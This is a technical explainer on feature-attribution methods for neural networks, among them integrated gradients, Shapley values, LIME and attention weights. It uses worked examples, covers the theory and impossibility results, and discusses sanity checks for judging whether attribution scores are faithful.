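score_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, this score is the term that each feature adds to the sum. If the output is instead the product of two features with values 2 and 3, the scores are (2 × 3, 3 × 2) = (6, 6). They add up to 12, twice the output, because each feature gets full credit for a product that depends on both.

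Both methods fail when the function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though x is the only input and the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation, and it is common in networks, where a feature can be so strongly present that slightly more or less of it does not change the output.

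### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's solution is to add up gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The network's input is the baseline at α = 0, the actual input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

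For f = xy with baseline (0, 0), the point at α is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x at that point is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the score for x is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for y is 2α, which averages 1, so the score for y is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores now add up to 6.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points. If the points are at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, the scores in this example add up to 6 + 6/m. With one point the sum is 12, the same as for gradient times input. With 20 points it is 6.3, and with 300 it is 6.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum each time and adding points if the error is too large.

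The method also revealed a fault in a network that predicts how molecules behave. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds, so it could not tell those atoms apart.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For attribution, the members are features. The researcher starts with no features present, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. With d features and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present,

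φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

In the product example, an absent feature takes its baseline value of 0. If x is added first, the output is 2 × 0 = 0, so x adds nothing and y then adds 6. If y is added first, the output is 0 × 3 = 0, so y adds nothing and x then adds 6. Each feature's average contribution is 3.

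Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the d features. There are 2^d subsets, which is over a million for 20 features. Researchers usually estimate the values instead, either by averaging over a random sample of feature orders or by using the regression method described below.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized Shapley values for explaining models, under the name SHAP. It defines v(S) differently, as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. Correlations between features therefore affect the scores, because one feature's value gives information about another's. But the paper's approximations mostly assume that features are independent.

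The difference matters when trying to find out which features a model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a model that computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. In their data, x = 5 and y = 5 occur together in one rare case, where the output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the rare case, so the expected-output version divides the 22.5 increase over the average equally between them and gives x a score of 11.25. In a model of diabetes progression that they trained, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, but this version still gave them non-zero scores. Replacing absent features with baseline values gave all seven a score of zero.

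Some researchers prefer the expected-output version because the other one runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, such as a very tall person with a baby's weight. This preference is reasonable if the aim is to learn which features carry information about the prediction. But the expected-output version is unsuitable for finding out which features a network uses, because a high score may reflect only a correlation in the data, as a high probe score can.

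### Local surrogate models

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model that imitates the network near one input. To explain a text classifier's output, the researcher deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the classifier on each damaged version, and fits a linear model

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z_i

where z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises

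Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) limits the number of words in the explanation. The coefficients φ_i are the scores. LIME needs only the network's outputs, not its weights, but it must run the network many times. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in one timing test, and they needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of an image network on the hardware of the time.

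For f = xy, LIME uses four versions of the input. The output is 6 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are 1 for the original, 1/2 for the versions with one feature missing and 1/4 for the version with neither. With no limit on the number of features, the best fit gives each feature a score of 4. With equal weights, each would score 3. The scores therefore depend on how the researcher defines closeness to the original input, which LIME does not specify.

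Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights makes the regression return exactly the Shapley values. For a version with k of the d features present, the weight is

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when all features are present or none are, which forces the linear model to match the network at both ends. This method, Kernel SHAP, is a common way to estimate Shapley values from a sample of versions.

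Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME's attribution scores showed that for one post it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

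The table gives the scores for (2, 3) with two baselines. The LIME scores use the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Method | Question it answers | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this feature increases slightly? | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | What would this feature add if the model were linear? | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | one backward pass |
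| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from the baseline builds up through this feature on a straight path? | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | usually 20–300 backward passes |
| Shapley values | How much does adding this feature change the output, averaged over all orders? | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2^d runs if exact |
| LIME | What weight does this feature get in a linear imitation of the model? | 4, 4 | 2.3, 3.3 | one run per sample, often thousands |

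### Choosing the baseline

With baseline (1, 1), integrated gradients and Shapley values both change from (3, 3) to (2, 3). The output at the baseline is now 1, so the two features share a difference of 5, and y gets more of it because y is further from its baseline value than x is. With baseline (0, 1), both methods give (4, 2), so x gets the higher score. The model and the input are the same in all three cases, so a ranking of features means little unless the researcher also reports the baseline.

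The scores compare the input with the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that has rejected someone's loan application. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant but a different level of education, age gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

The same property can also hide features that matter. Integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even if the network recognises an object by its dark outline. Similarly, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model for which, with an average baseline, a person of average height and weight gets scores of zero for both. Using an all-zeros baseline for that model makes the scores depend on what zero means, which can depend on how someone chose to code a feature such as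 gender.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no visible signal. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because a slight alteration to an image can stop a network from recognising the object in it. If that image were the baseline, the scores would partly describe the alteration. If no single baseline stands out, a researcher can compute the scores for many baselines drawn from the data and average them. The averaged scores then add up to the output minus the average output over those baselines.

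### The axioms

Since nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, researchers often justify a method by the general rules, or axioms, that it obeys.

| Axiom | What it requires | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | Gradient |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | Absolute value of the gradient |
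| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs, that feature's score is not zero | Gradient |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on scores zero | Shapley values with expected outputs |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values in the input and in the baseline get equal scores | Adding features in one fixed order |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | Deep SHAP |

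Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change. Completeness also implies sensitivity, since if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole difference in output. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the completeness of a removal in the last section.

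Deep SHAP speeds up the calculation by computing Shapley values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the scores can then depend on the order of the network's operations. Their example is a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then the third, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom because scores might otherwise reflect the network's architecture. But the axiom is also a limitation for someone studying mechanism. Because of it, scores for the inputs could not distinguish the two adding networks at the start, although scores for the hidden units could.

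Axioms can also single out one method. Shapley proved that, once v is fixed, only his formula satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved Lundberg and Lee's claim that a shorter list without symmetry is enough, by showing that scoring features by adding them in one fixed order also satisfies that list. Shapley's theorem leaves the choice of v open, and the y² example shows how much the scores depend on it. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

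Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline both satisfy every axiom in the table, but they can disagree. For min(x, y), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x the whole output of 1 because x is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each feature 1/2 because the output stays at 0 until both are present. For (x + y)³ at (5, 1) with the same baseline, integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice in the first case "somewhat subjective", which seems right, since the two methods measure different things. The axioms also don't guarantee that scores are useful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that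 complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model, as the next section explains.

### Scores for internal units

To score the units of a hidden layer, a researcher can treat the layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network and apply any of these methods there. The baseline is then a set of activations, for example those that the network produces on the baseline input. Another method, conductance, keeps the path in the input space and counts only the part of each gradient that passes through the chosen unit h:

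Cond_h = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα

Sarpong and Commey note that the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′). In a transformer, this holds for the residual stream as a whole but not for the neurons of one MLP, because the stream also carries information past them.

### What makes the scores causal

Geiger and colleagues derive the causal meaning of integrated gradients by writing out the definition of the gradient. Let x^α be the point at α on the path, and x^{α,ε} the same point with feature i increased by ε. Then

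IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ lim_{ε→0} [f(x^{α,ε}) − f(x^α)] / ε dα

The difference in square brackets is the effect on the output of an intervention that increases one feature and holds the others fixed. The integral averages these effects, per unit of increase, along the path.

In the product example, the midpoint of the path from (0, 0) is (1, 1.5), where the output is 1.5. Increasing x by 0.01 there raises the output to 1.515, a rate of 1.5. The rate rises steadily from 0 at the start of the path to 3 at the end, so its average is 1.5. Multiplying this average by 2, the total change in x, gives the score of 3. The same calculation works for a hidden unit if the layer's activations are treated as the input.

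A probe's score stays the same whatever the later layers do with the activations, as the two adding networks showed, so it does not have that meaning.

Sarpong and Commey, however, call gradient-based scores associational unless we make further assumptions about how the data arose. The two positions are compatible because they concern different causes. If a loan model gives a high score to an applicant's postcode, the postcode affects the model's output, but that doesn't show that moving would make the applicant more likely to repay.

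The scores also have a limited causal meaning. They average over very small interventions, nearly all at blended inputs that the network never receives in use, and this average need not match the effect of any larger change. In the example, resetting x to 0 lowers the output by 6, although x's score is 3. To find the effect of a particular replacement, researchers have to make it or estimate it with a gradient, as in attribution patching, which a later section describes.

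### Tokens and neutral tokens

A language model's input is a list of tokens, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Gradient methods therefore use the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens. Integrated gradients gives one score for each coordinate of each vector, and the researcher adds up the scores for each vector to get one score per token. Most of the blended vectors along the path from the baseline to the input don't match any token.

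Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. They had found that unimportant words tend to have short vectors after training, so a zero vector is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. This argument is weaker for current transformers, which rescale each vector before passing it to a layer, so a short vector can have as much influence as a long one. With the zero baseline, they found that a network for classifying questions used "how many" to predict that the answer was a number, which is sensible, but also used the name "charles" to predict a yes-or-no question.

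Another option is to use a real token as the neutral one. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the token that marks the end of a text. The model has at least seen this token in training, but it is hardly neutral in the middle of a sentence, where it would normally mean that the text is over. The ReAGent method uses a second language model to suggest plausible replacement words, which keeps the text natural but makes the scores depend on the second model too. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that deleting tokens can produce text unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the text is damaged, not because the missing word mattered.

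### Outputs of many tokens

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The log probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so by linearity a researcher can compute attribution scores for each token's log probability separately and add them up. Sundararajan and colleagues scored an English-to-German translation token by token, and the English "and" received most of the attribution for the German "und".

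When a model reasons in writing, adding up scores for the prompt misses part of the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Ann has 3 apples" and "Bob has twice as many", and the model writes "Bob has 6" and then "Together they have 9". The second step may use the 6 the model has just written and not draw directly on the sentence about Bob. Scores that connect the final step directly to the prompt would then be zero for that sentence, although the answer depends on it.

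Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, follows the influence through the intermediate steps. It first uses an ordinary attribution method to score the effect of every earlier token or sentence j on every generated one i. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the influences on each generated step add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence is

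Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A holds the direct influences, A² those that pass through one intermediate step, and so on. Suppose "Bob has 6" depends equally on the two prompt sentences, and the final step depends 0.3 on the sentence about Ann and 0.7 on "Bob has 6". The sentence about Ann then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the sentence about Bob gets 0.35 instead of 0.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four small Llama and Qwen models, using arithmetic word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They measured the fraction of relevant sentences that got within 50% of an equal share of the attribution. CAGE raised this fraction in 17 of 20 combinations of model and underlying method. For example, when the underlying method replaced one sentence at a time with end-of-text tokens, the fraction rose from 0.26 to 0.44 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With integrated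 gradients on the same model, it fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. No combination exceeded 0.64. The measure also assumes that the model relied equally on every relevant sentence, which may not be true. A test that deleted the highest-scoring sentences first gives stronger evidence. The probability of the original output fell faster with CAGE's scores in all 80 comparisons reported for the three datasets.

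CAGE loses some information by giving a score of zero to any sentence that makes an answer less likely. The shares also add up to 1, so a token the model would have written regardless of the prompt still distributes a full unit of influence. Multiplying shares along a chain assumes that influence passes on proportionally, so even if every direct score came from integrated gradients, the total would not have the causal meaning that Geiger and colleagues derived. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified model of influence, not as a description of the network's internal computation.

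Other studies trace influence through a model's written reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar table of token-to-token contributions for models that take images as well as text, so that an answer can be attributed to part of an image through the reasoning written in between. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fit a causal model to the steps of one piece of reasoning. Their method needs only the model's output probabilities, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of steps. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score the sentences of the reasoning and find that a few have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those in which the model makes a plan or reconsiders an earlier step.

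*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used attribution to study why models fail on problems that require linking several facts. For each prompt token, it subtracted the score for the wrong answer from the score for the right one. When the model answered wrongly, attribution was still concentrated on the facts it cited in its reasoning, which suggests that irrelevant facts had not distracted it. Where the cited facts differed from those that led to the right answer, the two sets got about equal attribution. The relevant facts were therefore still influencing the model when it failed, so the error must lie in how the model combined them, which scores for single tokens do not describe.

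## Checking what attribution scores imply

People usually compute attribution scores to find out what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In a study of clinical trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers computed Shapley values for the rules on which patients could join a trial, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival result.

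### One feature is enough

The inference can fail even for a model with a single feature. Completeness then requires that feature's score to equal the model's output minus its output at the baseline, so every complete method gives the same score. The table shows two such models at x = 1, with a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
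| x² − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

The first model's score of 0 suggests that x doesn't matter, but the output rises as soon as x does. The second model's positive score suggests that raising x would raise the output, but the output falls.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, has this problem. They treat the user's inference as a statistical test. The user picks a feature, a range around its current value, and two ways the output might behave over that range, such as rising and falling. Using only the scores, the user then decides whether to reject "rising" in favour of "falling".

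Specificity is the probability that the user keeps "rising" when the output does rise. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the output falls. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave in the stated way. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and rejects "rising" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

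The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image or a sample of training data. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), meet this condition because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

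The proof uses the freedom outside the range. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values from 0.5 to 1.5. Consider these two models:

A(x) = 0.5 + |x − 0.5|

B(x) = 1.5 − |x − 0.5|

Within the range, A(x) equals x and B(x) equals 2 − x, so A rises and B falls. Both models output 1 at the input and the baseline, so both get a score of 0. If a user who sees a score of 0 rejects "rising" with probability p, the specificity is at most 1 − p because of model A, and the sensitivity is at most p because of model B.

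Changing A's slope for inputs below 0.5 can give it any output at the baseline, and therefore any score, not just 0, without changing its behaviour in the range. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because when the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

A and B are contrived, and a worst-case guarantee can fail because of models that nobody would ever train. Bilodeau and colleagues have two replies to this, one of which is a result about averages. They take models of the form axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and show that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, although the stated result omits this condition. With n = 2 and a baseline equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the score is 0.36a − 1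 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. With a single baseline of 0.9, close to the input, they would differ only about 1% of the time.

Their other reply is an experiment in which they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (on subjects such as wine, credit and chess) and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. They recorded whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. On almost every dataset, scores from SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing. On the tables, three simpler methods sometimes did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the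 gradient over noisy copies of the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The results on tabular data are more worrying than those on images. For images, the researchers tested single pixels, and one pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much, so the test is hard for any method. People reading attribution scores for a photograph also usually care about regions rather than individual pixels.

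### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on changed inputs. For example, an applicant may want to know whether earning an extra 5,000 a year would have changed the decision. Running the model once with the higher income is enough to find out, without an attribution score.

A general question, such as whether any value within a range would change the output, takes more runs. Let ε be the smallest change in output that matters, δ the width of the range and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. If the researcher tries n random values of one feature and looks for a change, the specificity is 1 and

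sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 0.9. They present this as a guaranteed fallback, but a method that exploits known structure in the model could need far fewer runs.

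### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem is compatible with the causal interpretation of integrated gradients that Geiger and colleagues found. The slope of x² − x rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input and averages 0. The slope of 3x − 2x² falls from 3 to −1 and averages 1. Both scores are correct averages of the effects of small interventions along the path. But the user's question is only about the slope at the end of the path, which the average does not determine.

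The one-feature scores exactly measure a different causal effect, which is how much the output would change if someone reset x to the baseline. This doesn't generalize to several features, as the example of the product xy in the last section showed.

In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight and predict the effect of any change. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change, a test using the gradient can tell without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still have no guarantee. The gradient's guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, as the saturation example in the last section showed.

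The theorem also applies only to users who see nothing but the scores. Running the model to check a few predictions gives a user more information, as does each of the checks below.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

A score that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of this on saliency maps, which show the attribution scores of an image's pixels as a picture. Both tests resemble the comparison of probes on trained and untrained networks. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better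 than chance on new images, so if its maps look the same as those of a network trained on the true labels, they can't be showing how the images relate to those labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back to the input, which gives clean, detailed pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by GradCAM maps, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

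After several blocks of layers had been randomized, an observer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. The absolute values of the scores also still correlated with the original ones, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of a white digit on a black background is always visible. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily mistake one from a network trained on random labels for a sensible explanation.

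Later work questioned how much the tests prove. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise would pass with the best possible score. The usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero for unrelated noise patterns. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, so noise may explain part of their good result.

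Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should sometimes persist when the upper layers are randomised. A network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ ignores a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, so an accurate method must score it zero whether g is trained or random. Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one of these, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of the image in order of attribution score, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output much better than gradients or integrated gradients did, which is the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

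Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two things, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. In ordinary photographs the object is often the only thing with strong edges, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may well highlight the same pixels.

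Passing the randomisation test is therefore weak evidence for a method, because random noise also passes. Failing it is more informative, at least when all the weights are random, because Binder and colleagues' argument about g and φ does not apply then. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a fully random one gives no information about what the trained network learned on that task, even if the same method would do better on another task.

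### Deleting the features with the highest scores

A more direct check is to remove the features that a method ranks highest and see how much the model's performance drops. But performance may also drop because the altered images are unlike any the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the remaining pixels, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

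Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network after each deletion:

1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Hooker and colleagues did this five times for each setting.
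4. Repeat for other percentages, and compare with the same procedure on random pixels.

Deleting the features that a good method ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than deleting features at random. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the wrong ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the 4 informative ones were left.

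Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion on three large photo datasets, and usually did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random deletion. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

The scores describe the original network, not the new one, so this result doesn't show that integrated gradients are worthless. Suppose every photograph of a horse carries a watermark and the original network relies on nothing else. A method that marks the watermark is right, but a new network trained without the watermark can still learn to recognise horses, so accuracy hardly falls and the method gets a bad result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with duplicated information, where accuracy may not fall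 until every copy is gone. They recommend testing many removal percentages and looking for sudden drops in accuracy.

The results may also depend on how the deleted pixels are spread out. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A network can often reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by this test alone and recommends also reporting how much the scores vary between neighbouring pixels. The fixed replacement colour is another weak point. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several studies that criticised it, one of which proposed a modified test called remove and debias.

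Retraining a large language model for every deletion is infeasible, so researchers make milder changes to the input instead. One approach keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets it to zero. If the scores are good, the model's prediction should stay the same. Huang and Chan found that this is a flawed way to compare attribution methods, because a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text.

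Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those numbers, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both put the words in the same order. The first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second about 1.07, so the first will probably look better just because the model sees more of the sentence. Huang and Chan fix this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

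(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

where m is the number of words, s_i the score of word i, and π the share of words to keep. With π = 0.5, the first method needs α = 1 and the second α = 0.5, after which their scores are identical. Repeating the test for many values of π shows whether a few words are enough to support the prediction or whether the evidence is spread over the text.

In tests on Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's attribution method did well when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. Their correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve the problem that Hooker and colleagues raised, because language models aren't normally trained on texts in which some vectors are zero. Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways to run the test. If the model recomputes its attention for the damaged text, the result includes its adjustment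 to the missing words. Holding attention fixed at its original values isolates the loss of those words' content.

### When methods disagree

Since every check has its problems, many people compute scores with several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always compared methods this way, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and didn't expect the scores themselves to match.

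Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement between attribution methods, then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, rank agreement (the share of the top 11 words that two methods place in exactly the same position) was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels was 0.001.

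Some of these numbers understate or overstate how much the methods agree. Rank agreement is very strict. If one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, C, D, E, A, their rank agreement is 0, although four of the five features have moved by only one place. Simple overlap can overstate agreement. One dataset had seven features, and two random choices of five out of seven share 71% of their members on average.

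Disagreement also doesn't show that a method is wrong. On the tables of data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected from the formulas, because the first pair measures slope and the second multiplies it by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. A feature with a steep slope and a value near the baseline therefore ranks high under the first pair and low under the second. The sensible response is to work out which question the scores need to answer. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, however, people in 86% of responses either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

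Agreement between two explanation methods does not show that either is accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds such agreement to the training objective, so that developers can adjust how much a model's explanations differ. Two methods may also share an error, as integrated gradients and SHAP do for x² − x.

### The dispute over attention

Transformers seem to come with attribution scores built in. To update a token's vector, an attention layer gives each token a weight λ_i and adds up Σ λ_i v_i, where v_i is the information available from token i. The weights sum to 1, so they look like shares of importance. This reading led to a dispute in 2019, which Barez and colleagues mention in their history of the field.

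In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. They could often shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, while barely changing the prediction. They argued that if quite different weights give the same prediction, the original weights can't be the explanation for it.

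Different weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have values of 2, 2 and 5, the weighted sum is 2.6 whether the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 or 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A token whose value is 0 contributes nothing to the sum, even with a weight of 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a trained network's attention weights can't vary freely from sentence to sentence, because the network computes them all with the same parameters, which were learned together with the rest of the network. A fair challenge would therefore require training a whole network that makes the same predictions with different attention. They trained such networks, then tested the weights by fixing them inside a simpler model that processed each word separately. This model performed better with the original weights than with the alternative ones,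 so the original weights contained useful information about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found datasets on which equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could hardly explain anything there.

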